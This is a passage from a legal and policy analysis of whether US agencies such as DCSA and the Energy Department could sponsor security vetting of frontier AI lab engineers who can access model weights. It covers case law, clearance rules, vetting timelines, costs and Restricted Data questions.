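Later decisions gave the government more discretion, mostly where it was protecting its own secrets or premises. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state who needed a security clearance to keep his job. The Navy refused him one because he had convictions for assault and for illegally possessing a gun, had left two other convictions off his job application, and had admitted to past drinking problems, according to a Department of Justice filing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of that refusal. It reasoned that a president's power to control access to national security information comes from the Constitution, and that predicting who will misuse that information is a task for the agencies.

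Officials often cite the case for much more than that. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, objected that the dispute began over what Congress meant in a statute, and that officials were using the Court's broader remarks to claim almost unchecked presidential power. Lawyers have also disagreed about whether an employee who loses a clearance can still bring a constitutional claim, such as one for discrimination. *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, called this "a recurring source of confusion". But lower courts have mostly deferred to the government. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a 1990 case about a defence contractor's employee, the Ninth Circuit held that nobody has a protected interest in a clearance, which makes it difficult for a cleared worker today to win as Greene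 did.

A sponsor of lab vetting would have trouble claiming the same deference, because the two engineers need no access to classified information. The government's best answer is a 2013 decision by the Federal Circuit, a specialist appeals court, which extended *Egan* to federal jobs that are designated sensitive but don't require such access, though the engineers work for a private employer.

The same distinction appears in *NASA v. Nelson*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs it under contract. When the government extended its standard background checks to contractors, 28 Caltech employees in low-risk jobs objected. They opposed a form that asked about recent drug use and treatment for it, and the open-ended questions that investigators sent to references and landlords. Caltech had told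 them they would lose their jobs if they didn't take part.

All eight justices who heard the case sided with NASA. Six of them assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some interest in keeping personal information private, and found the questions reasonable, partly because the Privacy Act limited what NASA could do with the answers. The other two thought there was no such right. For a lab programme, the decision suggests that a privacy challenge to ordinary vetting questions would probably fail. But the Court stressed that the government was managing its own operations, and it had no reason to decide what process NASA would owe an employee it rejected.

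Government ownership had also mattered earlier, in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), where a naval commander barred a cook named Rachel Brawner from the Navy gun factory where she worked in the cafeteria. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Greene* and let the ban stand, although she had received no hearing. No federal official controls entry to OpenAI's headquarters the way a commander controls entry to a naval installation.

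### If the lab is free to ignore the advice

Supporters of a voluntary programme can fairly argue that most of these cases involved compulsion. ERCO had to exclude Greene, and no shipowner could hire a seaman whom the Coast Guard had rejected. Under a partnership, the lab would request the check, the engineer would consent, and the lab would make the final decision. A more recent ruling, *Siegert v. Gilley* (1991), supports them. An Army hospital refused credentials to a psychologist after his former supervisor at another federal hospital wrote that he was inept, unethical and untrustworthy. The Supreme Court held that the damage to his reputation and job prospects did not violate his constitutional rights. An agency could argue that an unfavourable recommendation to a lab is no different from a bad reference.

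A lab may not feel free to ignore the government. On 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees, Just Security reports. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. A company with that experience would think hard before keeping a foreign engineer on sensitive work against official advice, especially because it would have to explain that decision if the engineer later stole something.

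An engineer who consents because refusing means losing access to the models has little choice. Even willingly agreeing to an investigation does not necessarily mean agreeing to lose work over allegations that nobody will disclose.

The argument that vetting is voluntary is strongest for a modest programme, in which the lab sometimes overrules the government and an engineer who gets a bad report can move to other work. It weakens as labs come to treat the government's recommendations as final. In either case, it answers only the complaint about unfair treatment. If an agency's mission does not cover the vetting, consent from the lab and the engineer does not change that. In *Greene*, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a right to be free from officials' unauthorised acts that substantially harm a person's property interests. Trump's statement that NSPM-11 creates no enforceable rights would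 not block a constitutional claim.

A cautious sponsor would therefore want an explicit presidential order or statute. It would also tell the engineer what the concerns were and hear the response before advising the lab. Such a fair hearing is manageable when the concern is an undisclosed debt or a false degree, but much harder when it comes from an intercepted message or a foreign source, the kind of information labs most need a sponsor for. Just Security's proposal to give labs only a recommendation closely resembles the Defense Department's 1955 rules, under which the contractor learned the result but the employee never saw the confidential reports.

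## Could the Defense Department's investigation agency be the sponsor?

DCSA already has the investigators, forms and databases for background investigations. But it investigates people at the request of other offices, and the rules about who can make a request are all written for cases where the person being investigated will do some kind of government work. Those rules are a bigger obstacle to vetting lab staff than cost or capacity.

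### How DCSA came to have two jobs

OPM ran most federal background investigations until 2019. A 2015 data breach at the agency compromised more than 21 million records, according to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*. Executive Order 13869 moved the work to the Defense Department, which gave it to the Defense Security Service, an agency that already supervised contractors, and renamed that agency DCSA. A similar breach could also endanger labs, because a file of engineers' debts, relatives and friends abroad would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service that wanted model weights.

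The order changed who conducts investigations but didn't change whom the government may investigate. Section 1564 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers Defense Department investigations, doesn't widen that group much. It lets the Secretary of Defense speed up clearance investigations for certain people, such as department and contractor personnel in sensitive duties critical to national security, but not for an engineer who trains a commercial model.

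DCSA has two jobs. The larger is investigating people, and other agencies pay it for each case. The other is supervising companies that handle classified information, under the National Industrial Security Program. President George H. W. Bush created the program in 1993 with Executive Order 12829, and its detailed rules are in Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. DCSA runs it for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, according to Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* (2026). The trade news site ClearanceJobs reports about 12,500 cleared contractor facilities.

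In this supervisory role, DCSA looks at a company's owners, managers and security practices as well as its staff. That breadth could help the labs, but the programme exists to protect classified information. If a lab had a secure room for a military project, DCSA would oversee that room and the people who used it. The servers holding the weights of the lab's commercial models would generally be outside the programme, even if the weights were worth far more to a foreign government.

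### The contract rule, step by step

A company can't join the programme by asking. Under the rule that eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* reproduces, the process for most companies runs as follows:

1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, sponsors the company because it must have classified access to take part in a contract or agreement. This can happen while companies are still competing for the work.
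2. DCSA confirms that the company needs the access to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one.
3. DCSA examines the company. It must be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager and two security officials must be eligible for clearances. Foreign owners must not have so much influence that clearing the company would be against the national interest, which could be a problem for a lab that has sold large stakes to foreign state funds.
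4. The company names the employees who need access. They cannot apply for themselves either, and their access must be essential to a classified contract, as the job-board guide *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance* explains.
5. DCSA investigates and adjudicates each employee. Someone it intends to refuse can use the hearing rights in Executive Order 10865.

Executive Order 12968 applies the same test of need to individuals and requires agencies to keep the number of people they clear to a minimum. Part 117 also forbids contractors from requesting clearances to build a reserve of cleared staff. So a lab couldn't take on one small classified project and use it to clear everyone who handles weights.

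Suppose the department hired the lab in the worked example to adapt a model to secret battlefield data, and the lab assigned the US engineer to the project. DCSA could clear that engineer and keep checking for new arrests and debts. As a side effect, those checks would also help protect the commercial weights. But a colleague who had the same access to the weights and wasn't on the project would not be checked.

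The department could try to create a need for classified access by giving lab staff threat briefings. NSPM-11 lists threat intelligence among the help that agencies may give labs, and the best intelligence about attempts to steal weights is probably classified. A lab's security chief would need to see it, and perhaps a few senior engineers would too. Homeland Security already clears some people in private companies on a similar basis. It would be much harder to claim that hundreds of engineers needed the briefings, especially if the briefings were an excuse to investigate them.

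### Pilots that clear companies early

The contract rule has long frustrated technology companies. A company may need classified information to find out what the military wants, but can't get that information until the military has work for it. Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026) calls this a "catch-22". The Defense Department has run several experiments to get round this problem.

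The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, announced a pilot scheme called BRIDGES in 2022. It offered to sponsor companies for clearances so that they could discuss classified problems with officials, and paid them $50,000 a year to take part, as HS Today's *DARPA Taps New Small Business Innovation Sources for Classified Efforts* reported. DARPA finished the pilot in 2025 after supporting 19 companies. A Space Force scheme called ACES now builds on BRIDGES, but a company must still find a government sponsor with "an identified need for a classified engagement", the officer in charge said in ExecutiveGov's *SSC's COMSO Seeks Faster Classified Industry Access via ACES*.

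The newest pilot, a 36-month programme called CLASS ACT, goes further. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, opened it on 24 September 2026. The programme sponsors companies before any specific contract requires them to have clearance, according to Holland & Knight's *The Pentagon's New Program To Help Companies Obtain A Facility Security Clearance* (2026). Defense Daily's *DIU Seeks Commercial Tech, Private Capital For Counter-UxS In Maritime Environment* traces it to a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The opening round was for companies that make equipment to detect and stop unmanned craft at sea, and for investors in that field. Applications closed on 13 October, so a frontier AI lab would have to wait for a round on a suitable topic.

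CLASS ACT is a useful precedent because it separates the sponsor from the investigator within one department. DIU chooses the companies, provides the reason for clearing them and will hold each clearance, probably for more than a year, according to its strategy chief, Sarah Pearson. DCSA decides whether a company can be cleared, and Pearson called it "the authority" in DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026). A Defense Department programme for labs could divide the work the same way.

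However, the pilot would not reach most lab staff. It drops the requirement for a contract but still requires a need for classified access, because its purpose is to let companies see secret military problems and adapt their products to them. The same is true of BRIDGES and ACES. The rules for investors in CLASS ACT also require a firm's key managers to be US citizens, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Seeks Investors in Counter-Unmanned Systems Technology*. None of these programmes would vet either engineer just for having access to the weights.

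### Investigations that don't lead to a clearance

DCSA does vet many people who will never handle classified information. It sells investigations in five tiers. Tier 1 is for low-risk jobs, Tiers 2 and 4 are for public trust positions, and Tiers 3 and 5 are for national security positions, including those that need Secret and Top Secret clearances. The contract rule controls access to classified information, so it doesn't prevent an agency from ordering an investigation that isn't for such access. The agency must still show that the government may vet people in that position.

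DCSA's Expedited Screening Protocol, one of its cheaper products, is closer to what the labs need. In 2017 Congress told the Defense Department to set up a central process for screening people who present a foreign risk and need access to its systems, facilities, personnel or information, and the protocol is the result. According to DCSA's (2025) price list for fiscal year 2027, the agency uses it on foreign military students, among others, and sells it to agencies outside the department at $74 for a standard review. The protocol is designed for people with foreign connections and foreign students can go through it, so it doesn't require someone to be a US citizen or a candidate for a clearance.

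The foreign engineer could therefore go through this screening in practice. The legal difficulty is that Congress was concerned with access to the department's property, while the engineer has access to the lab's property. An engineer who maintained a model on a military network might qualify, but one who only helped train the next commercial model probably would not.

The Defense Department's role as a customer could bring it closer to sponsoring vetting for both engineers. It could require any lab that sells it a model to have the people who can copy or alter that model's weights vetted, even if the contract were unclassified. The department would have its own reason to require this, because tampering with the weights could harm the military units that used the model. This is probably the best argument for a Defense Department sponsor. Under such a contract, the lab's work would be at least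 arguably "in support of" a federal agency, which is the test for a sensitive position in the government's vetting orders.

One drawback is that such a clause would apply only to labs that sell to the department and to the models it buys. It could miss an unreleased model, which might be the one a spy would most want. It would also make vetting a condition of selling to the department, whereas NSPM-11 describes partnerships with willing companies. A lab could refuse the sale, but engineers at a lab that accepted would have less choice about being vetted.

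### The foreign engineer and limited access

The citizenship requirement for clearances excludes even permanent residents. An exception called a limited access authorization lets a foreign national see particular classified information without holding a clearance.

Executive Order 12968 sets strict conditions. There must be compelling reasons connected to an agency's mission, and the person must have special expertise. Access is limited to a specific project or contract, and to information that the United States could release to the person's own country. Investigators must be able to look into the previous ten years of the person's life. Part 117 also requires that no suitable US citizen be readily available, and it bars access to Top Secret information.

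A leading AI researcher might well meet the expertise test. A British or Australian engineer might meet the other tests, but a Chinese engineer would probably fail because the government could release so little classified information to China. The authorization is useless, though, to anyone who doesn't need classified information. Like a clearance, it depends on the contract rule.

Clearance standards could cause problems even for the US engineer. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on how the government could recruit AI experts in a crisis, the Institute for Law & AI warned that rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage experts, especially in places like Silicon Valley. An adjudicator who applied those rules when deciding who could access commercial weights might reject someone who posed little risk of stealing them. A sponsor could choose different criteria, but DCSA's adjudicators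 would then need new guidance and training.

### How long vetting takes

DCSA has become much faster over the past year. High-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 67 days to investigate in the quarter that ended in June 2026, down from 157 days three quarters earlier. Moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, fell from 68 days to 49. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials that oversees vetting reform. They leave out the slowest tenth of cases, as the council used to do. With those cases included, high-risk cases averaged 82 days against a target of 45, and moderate-risk cases averaged 57 days against a target of 15.

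The investigation is only part of the wait. In the quarter that ended in March, high-risk cases across the government took an average of 148 days from the first request for information to the final decision, and moderate-risk cases took 85, excluding the slowest tenth. Company staff have tended to wait longer. In the last quarter of 2025, Top Secret cases for industry took 227 days and Secret cases took 156, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The government-wide figures for that quarter were 205 days for high-risk cases and 92 for moderate-risk cases.

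All these numbers may be unreliable. According to the job-board guide *What DCSA Actually Does*, a December 2025 GAO review found that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, and that a third of it was off by more than 20 percent. The recent improvement is so large that it is probably real, but a lab shouldn't plan its hiring around a particular number of days.

Delay would also affect the two engineers differently from most people in DCSA's queue, because they already have access to the weights, whereas a new federal employee may wait at home for a decision. The lab would have to either let them keep working for several months or take them off the work before anyone had found anything wrong. For new recruits, the lab could use an early decision based on quick record checks, as federal agencies do. About 80 percent of workers who go through federal vetting start their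 jobs this way.

### Backlog and computers

The queue shrank from 259,000 cases in late 2024 to 101,000 in March 2026, then grew to 121,000 by June. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a higher June figure of more than 152,000 and doesn't explain the difference. It attributes the growth to more requests from the military and other agencies, and to alerts from continuous vetting that investigators must follow up. Follow-up cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

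A DCSA official, Mark Nehmer, estimated that changes in how the Pentagon buys commercial technology would lead to about 43,000 clearance requests a year, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. DCSA hopes to cope partly by using AI for small decisions and leaving the final judgement to people. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that the agency has been handling only 1,500 to 1,700 requests a year to clear companies, and that it sends back 67 percent of them as incomplete. A lab new to the system should expect to make mistakes with the paperwork.

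Continuous vetting now covers 78 percent of the workforce that the government intends to enrol, but only 54 percent of people in non-sensitive public trust jobs. The council rates progress on this part of the reforms as "poor" because DCSA has been late in improving the service, and it doesn't expect everyone to be enrolled until September 2028. DCSA stopped selling old-style periodic reinvestigations in June, so a sponsor that wanted repeated checks would normally have to use continuous vetting.

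DCSA planned to add recurring FBI name checks and automatic notices of new arrests to the service in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The name checks could matter for labs because they might show that an engineer had appeared in an FBI file since the original investigation, which a search of credit and court records would miss. They would not reveal a secret relationship that the FBI didn't know about.

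DCSA's replacement computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), is the weakest part of the operation. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. DCSA paused the project in early 2024 after missing several deadlines. GAO told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* (2026) that earlier cost estimates and schedules had been unreliable. Legis1 reports a projected total cost of $4.6 billion, including another $2.2 billion through 2031. A programme for labs would probably need its own forms, categories and disclosure rules, and DCSA would have to build them while still struggling to finish the basic system. The added records would be a smaller problem, since the system holds millions and lab staff would add only a few thousand.

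### What it would cost to vet 3,000 people

DCSA's prices for fiscal year 2027 depend on the tier and the customer. The Defense Department's price includes adjudication, while other agencies pay only for the investigation.

| Tier | Other agencies, investigation only | Defense Department, with adjudication |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tier 1 | $197 | $338 |
| Tier 2 | $455 | $735 |
| Tier 3 | $455 | $735 |
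| Tier 4 | $4,460 | $4,810 |
| Tier 5 | $5,890 | $6,240 |
| Continuous vetting, per year | $83.40 | $94.80 |

This illustrative calculation assumes that a sponsor vets 3,000 people across several labs. The 500 who can move raw weights or switch off safeguards get a Tier 5 investigation, and the other 2,500 get Tier 3. Both tiers examine foreign influence, which makes them more suitable than the public trust tiers. The calculation also assumes that DCSA would sell these investigations for people who aren't seeking clearances.

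DCSA charges extra for checks abroad and for longer interviews when a case raises concerns. Because so many AI researchers have lived abroad, the example assumes half the staff need international checks at $990 each and the foreign-risk screening at $74. It also assumes half the Tier 3 group need an additional interview at $1,056.

| Item | Sponsor outside the Defense Department | Defense Department sponsor |
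|---|---:|---:|
| 500 Tier 5 investigations | $2,945,000 | $3,120,000 |
| 2,500 Tier 3 investigations | $1,137,500 | $1,837,500 |
| Continuous vetting of 3,000 people for a year | $250,200 | $284,400 |
| International checks for 1,500 | $1,485,000 | $1,485,000 |
| Foreign-risk screening for 1,500 | $111,000 | $111,000 |
| Additional interviews for 1,250 | $1,320,000 | $1,320,000 |
| **Total for the first year** | **$7,248,700** | **$8,157,900** |

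The first year would cost roughly $2,400 to $2,700 a person, which is very little compared with what a frontier lab pays its engineers. Later years would be cheaper, except for new recruits and cases that needed further review. Putting everyone through Tier 5 would raise the cost of the basic investigations to $17.7 million for a sponsor outside the department. The table leaves out the cost of the sponsor's own staff, any appeals and, for a sponsor outside the department, the adjudicators. In a small programme, those costs could easily exceed DCSA's bill.

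The effect on the queue would also be small, since 3,000 cases are about 2.5 percent of the 121,000 pending in June. But these cases would be harder than average because many would involve long periods abroad. Many of the interviews would also be around San Francisco, so a surge could slow other cases there.

The labs could not buy investigations directly from DCSA, even if they were willing to pay $8 million between them. DCSA takes orders under agreements with other agencies, and with few exceptions it won't start work until the customer has committed the money.

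### Could DCSA act alone?

DCSA investigates people for sponsors and, in Defense Department cases, also adjudicates. It has no programme under which it could open a case on either engineer on its own initiative. It depends on customers for its income and on other offices to identify who needs vetting and why. If it acted as sponsor, it would have to invent a need that, under its own rules, someone else is supposed to demonstrate, and then judge whether that need was sufficient.

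The Defense Department as a whole is a more plausible sponsor. Its Secretary has a task under NSPM-11 that may include helping with vetting, and the department buys AI models. An office that buys them could ask DCSA to investigate the US engineer without requesting a clearance, and to screen the foreign engineer for foreign risk. The legal basis would be reasonably strong if both engineers worked on a model that the department used. If they worked only on commercial models, the department would need a new presidential order or statute, despite DCSA's long experience of vetting contractors.

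## Could the Energy Department be the sponsor?

The Energy Department's vetting has a firmer basis than the Defense Department's. Congress wrote a clearance system for nuclear secrets into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, while Defense clears contractors' staff mainly under presidential orders. Energy also has 17 national laboratories, and Horizon notes that their supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. NSPM-11 names the Energy Secretary as one of the four officials who must offer AI companies help. But the Atomic Energy Act protects nuclear information and material, and a commercial AI model does not obviously count as either.

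### A clearance system that Congress wrote

The system protects Restricted Data, which means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that Energy has declassified.

Section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2165) bars people from Restricted Data until the government has investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty". The Energy Department must then decide that their access "will not endanger the common defense and security". The text still names the Atomic Energy Commission, whose powers now belong to the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

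Contractors and licensees must promise in writing to enforce this rule, but a separate subsection covers anyone to whom the Energy Department gives access, with or without a contract. Vetting under the Act therefore depends on what a person can see, whereas the Defense Department's rules mostly require some government work as well. Supporters of lab vetting want to apply the Act's approach to people who can see model weights.

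Section 145 also gives Energy the kind of explicit authority that the Supreme Court found missing in *Greene v. McElroy*. That would help Energy defend a decision to deny someone access to Restricted Data, but not to a commercial model.

The Energy Department decides who gets a clearance but relies on other agencies to investigate. The Act assigns investigations to OPM, whose investigators have since moved to DCSA. The FBI takes over when an investigation raises doubts about someone's loyalty, and the President can also assign it a whole class of cases. Most engineers in an Energy programme would therefore join the same DCSA queue as those in a Defense Department programme. Energy can also accept another agency's investigation if that agency granted the person a clearance.

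### Q and L authorizations

The Energy Department calls its nuclear clearances access authorizations. A Q authorization lets its holder see Restricted Data at any classification level and handle the most sensitive nuclear material. An L authorization covers Restricted Data at the lowest level, Confidential, and less sensitive nuclear material. A Top Secret clearance does not include either authorization. Holders of a Q or an L can see only the data they need for their work.

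The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), also called Order 472.2A, sets the conditions for granting these authorizations. It covers the department's own staff, job applicants, consultants, contractors' employees and people from other agencies. Officials may not process a clearance merely to:

- create a pool of cleared employees
- prepare for classified work that nobody has specified
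- decide whether someone is fit for a contractor's job

These restrictions would prevent an AI lab from using a Q clearance as a general certificate of trustworthiness. The department could change the order without Congress because it is an internal document, but a new order could not extend the Act to non-nuclear information.

Only US citizens can hold a Q or L clearance. Like the Defense Department, the Energy Department can grant a foreign national a limited access authorization, but only when it urgently needs the person's skills for one of its own missions. Training a commercial model would not meet that test.

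Energy's adjudicators make each decision under Part 710 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They weigh favourable and unfavourable information using the same national guidelines as other agencies, and resolve doubts in favour of national security. Someone who faces a refusal can request a hearing before an administrative judge.

The Energy Department tells the employer its final decision on an applicant, according to the department's *Defense Nuclear Security*, so it already reports vetting results to private companies. Applicants must pass a drug test. The department also considers it a concern if an applicant associates with a roommate who uses illegal drugs, and it counts marijuana as illegal even where state law allows it. Clearance standards on drug use already cause difficulty for Silicon Valley engineers, and these rules would add to it.

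### Access permits

Some companies can obtain Restricted Data for their own business, without a government contract. They need an access permit under Part 725 of title 10, which eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* sets out. The process has five main steps:

1. The company applies in its own name and lists its directors, their citizenship and any foreign control. It also estimates how many employees will need clearances.
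2. It explains how it would use the data. A potential business use is enough for most Confidential data. For Secret data, the company must show a need linked to specific work.
3. Energy issues a permit, normally for two years. The permit doesn't entitle any individual to see Restricted Data.
4. An Energy office processes an access authorization for each employee who needs the data and reviews the company's plans for protecting it.
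5. The company pays Energy's charges for the clearances.

The department's permit system is the closest existing model for a lab programme. A private company asks for help with its own commercial work, a federal agency sponsors its staff, and the company pays. Part 710 expressly covers permit holders' employees, so they get the same hearing rights as contractors' staff.

The Energy Department imposes much heavier conditions on access to the most detailed uranium enrichment data. Most companies must pay $25,000 for the permit. They must also report to the department every quarter and let its staff inspect equipment and technical information they develop under the permit. A sponsor that wanted to check an AI lab's security as well as its engineers could borrow from these terms, but the lab would need a reason to accept them. Enrichment companies accept them to get secrets they cannot obtain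 elsewhere.

The permit route is still open. The Energy Department issued a new version of its *Application for Access Permit* in December 2023, and eCFR listed Part 725 as still in force in August 2026. There seems to be no public count of current permits, so it's hard to know how often companies use them.

Part 725 could eventually expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, would have given dozens of regulations an automatic end date. Part 725 would have lapsed after five years unless the department extended it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Relying on these permits would therefore carry some risk for a sponsor planning a long programme.

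A bigger obstacle is that a frontier AI lab would struggle to show that it needs the data. The available categories include reactor technology, uranium enrichment, plutonium production at two old weapons sites, and nuclear engines for rockets and ramjets. They exclude Top Secret information and anything about weapons design. So a lab could not use a permit to get the information most relevant to whether its model could help someone build a bomb.

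A lab might legitimately qualify if it were developing AI tools for reactor designers. The Energy Department could clear the US citizens who needed reactor data for that project. As with a classified defence contract, any protection for the commercial weights would be a side effect. Order 472.2A's ban on clearance pools would stop the lab from adding everyone who handles the weights to the project. The department can waive Part 725's requirements where the law allows, but a waiver would not turn commercial weights into Restricted Data.

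### Are model weights Restricted Data?

If the weights themselves were Restricted Data, Energy would have a statutory duty to control who could see them. The best argument that they qualify is that the definition covers "all data" on its three subjects, with no exception for private work. Most government secrets become classified only when an official classifies them, but a doctrine called "born secret" treats nuclear secrets as classified from the moment anyone creates them. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that the Act's rules may well apply to AI.

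Energy has used this power over private technology before. In 2001 it classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. A model that could reliably explain how to build a working weapon would presumably contain the necessary information in its weights, even if nobody could locate it. It might not matter that the model had learned everything from public documents. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the author said he had not used classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

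The main counterargument is that a general-purpose model's weights don't concern nuclear weapons in any ordinary sense. The model produces poems, computer code and tax advice, and perhaps also some dangerous physics. Classifying all the weights as nuclear data because of a few possible answers would be like classifying a university library because a clever reader could work out a bomb design from its books. The Energy Department could instead classify just the dangerous answers.

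If all the weights were treated as Restricted Data, every engineer with access would need a Q or L clearance, as would many of the people who run the servers. Almost all foreign employees would lose access, and companies could no longer publish weights. Congress gave no sign in 1954 that it wanted Energy to control a general technology in this way, and Section 146 of the Act denies Energy any power to restrict information beyond what the law grants. Courts would probably read the definition cautiously. The Supreme Court read the Magnuson Act that way in *Schneider v. Smith*, where it refused to infer a power to screen seamen's beliefs from a power to protect ships.

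The case for classification is much stronger for a model trained on nuclear secrets. The national laboratories' supercomputers simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects, and the results can be used to train AI models, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. If Energy used classified simulations to adapt a copy of a commercial model, the adapted copy might well reveal Restricted Data, and Energy would have good reason to limit access to people with a Q clearance. The original model would still fall outside the Atomic Energy Act, so the engineers who trained it would not need vetting unless they also worked on the adapted copy.

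Energy has claimed government-wide authority over Restricted Data, so its view would carry weight within the executive branch. But it has an incentive not to test the broadest reading of that term, because a court that rejected that reading might also narrow the born-secret doctrine, which Energy needs to protect actual bomb designs.

### The results of nuclear tests

Test results fit the definition more easily than weights do. An expert testing whether a model gives useful help with nuclear weapons has to compare its answers with the correct ones, which are often classified. A report that marked which answers were correct could therefore reveal weapons information even if the model had only been guessing.

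The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). President Biden directed the department to develop tests that could use Restricted Data in his *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, which Trump has since rescinded.

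An AI lab employee who needed to read detailed test results would need a Q or L clearance, and Energy could justify the request without pretending that the model's weights were nuclear secrets. But this might apply to only a few people, because Energy could run the tests with its own cleared staff and tell the lab only whether the model had passed. Experts consulted for Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also suggested avoiding much of the need for classified information by studying threats to nuclear facilities and materials instead of weapons development. And an engineer can copy a model's weights without seeing its test results.

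### Using Energy's laboratories and computers

The Energy Department can also set conditions for people who use its property. This authority doesn't depend on the definition of Restricted Data, and it puts the department in a similar position to NASA in *NASA v. Nelson*, where the government was managing its own operations.

For example, an AI company's engineer would need the appropriate authorization to install a model on a Los Alamos supercomputer that held Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024) requires officials to put security rules into contracts for such work and to examine foreign ownership of the companies involved. *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities*, a provision of the U.S. Code, also requires section 145 investigations for certain people who work around Restricted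 Data at Energy sites.

If the computer held only unclassified research, the national laboratory could apply lighter checks before giving the engineer a badge or an account. Either way, the vetting would cover only people who worked on the joint project, not colleagues who trained the company's next model in its own data centre. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so Energy would also have to make sure all sites applied the same standards.

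The Genesis Mission, Energy's main programme for using AI in science, could reach somewhat more people. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Secretary of Energy to set procedures for vetting and authorizing outside users and collaborators. That instruction is firmer than NSPM-11, which makes help with vetting optional. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to work with Energy on the mission.

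But the vetting is for people who want to use the mission's data, models and computers. A company could take part by sending a small team or by giving government scientists access to its model. Neither arrangement would require Energy to vet the engineers who could copy the original weights. Energy could make vetting them a condition of partnership, but it would then be using the programme to protect the company's property, which is not the order's stated reason for vetting.

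### Data centres on federal land

Being a landlord might give Energy more influence. In 2025 it selected four sites for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Horizon reports that NSPM-11 also calls for Energy to commission new high-security computing facilities.

The Energy Department could require a tenant to have technicians and guards vetted before they entered the site. It could also try to extend vetting to anyone who could copy weights from the servers, including engineers who logged in from San Francisco. This second requirement would reach the right people, both citizens and foreigners.

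The tenant might be a cloud company, though, rather than the AI lab, and Energy would then need the tenant to impose the same condition on its customer. The lab could avoid the requirement by training its model elsewhere, although cheaper electricity or quicker construction might persuade it to use federal land. A lease can require a company to keep unvetted people off a server, but it cannot expand the government's powers to investigate them. Access to criminal records would still be a problem, because the federal law governing it doesn't list private data-centre security among the purposes it allows.

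### Foreign visitors and counterintelligence

Foreigners often work on unclassified research at the national laboratories, and the Energy Department has a separate process for reviewing them. The review considers who they are, where they come from and what they want to see, and it can cover remote access as well as visits in person.

Visitors from countries that Energy considers sensitive need a further check before they can enter the non-public parts of a nuclear weapons laboratory. This "indices check" uses information about crime and espionage from the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence. Congress has since barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from those laboratories unless Energy grants a waiver.

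An indices check is more promising for the foreign engineer than any form of clearance. It doesn't require citizenship, and it searches government files that an AI company cannot see. But it is much narrower than a full investigation and, like DCSA's planned FBI name checks, finds only what is already on file. It exists to protect Energy's sites, so an engineer who never asked to use one would have no reason to go through it, and it doesn't cover US citizens.

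Energy's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence could help interpret the results of such a check. Under the 2024 security order, it shares relevant findings with other parts of the department and alerts officials hosting classified visits by foreign nationals to intelligence concerns. Its work therefore involves Energy's employees, contractors and visitors. It could also give AI companies threat briefings under NSPM-11, but the security order gives it no general role in investigating their staff.

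### What Energy could do for the two engineers

If the two engineers train a commercial model in their company's own data centre, none of these processes covers them. Congress could authorise vetting for people who can copy advanced models, much as it requires fingerprint checks for workers at civilian nuclear plants. The Energy Department cannot extend vetting to these engineers by issuing more Q authorizations.

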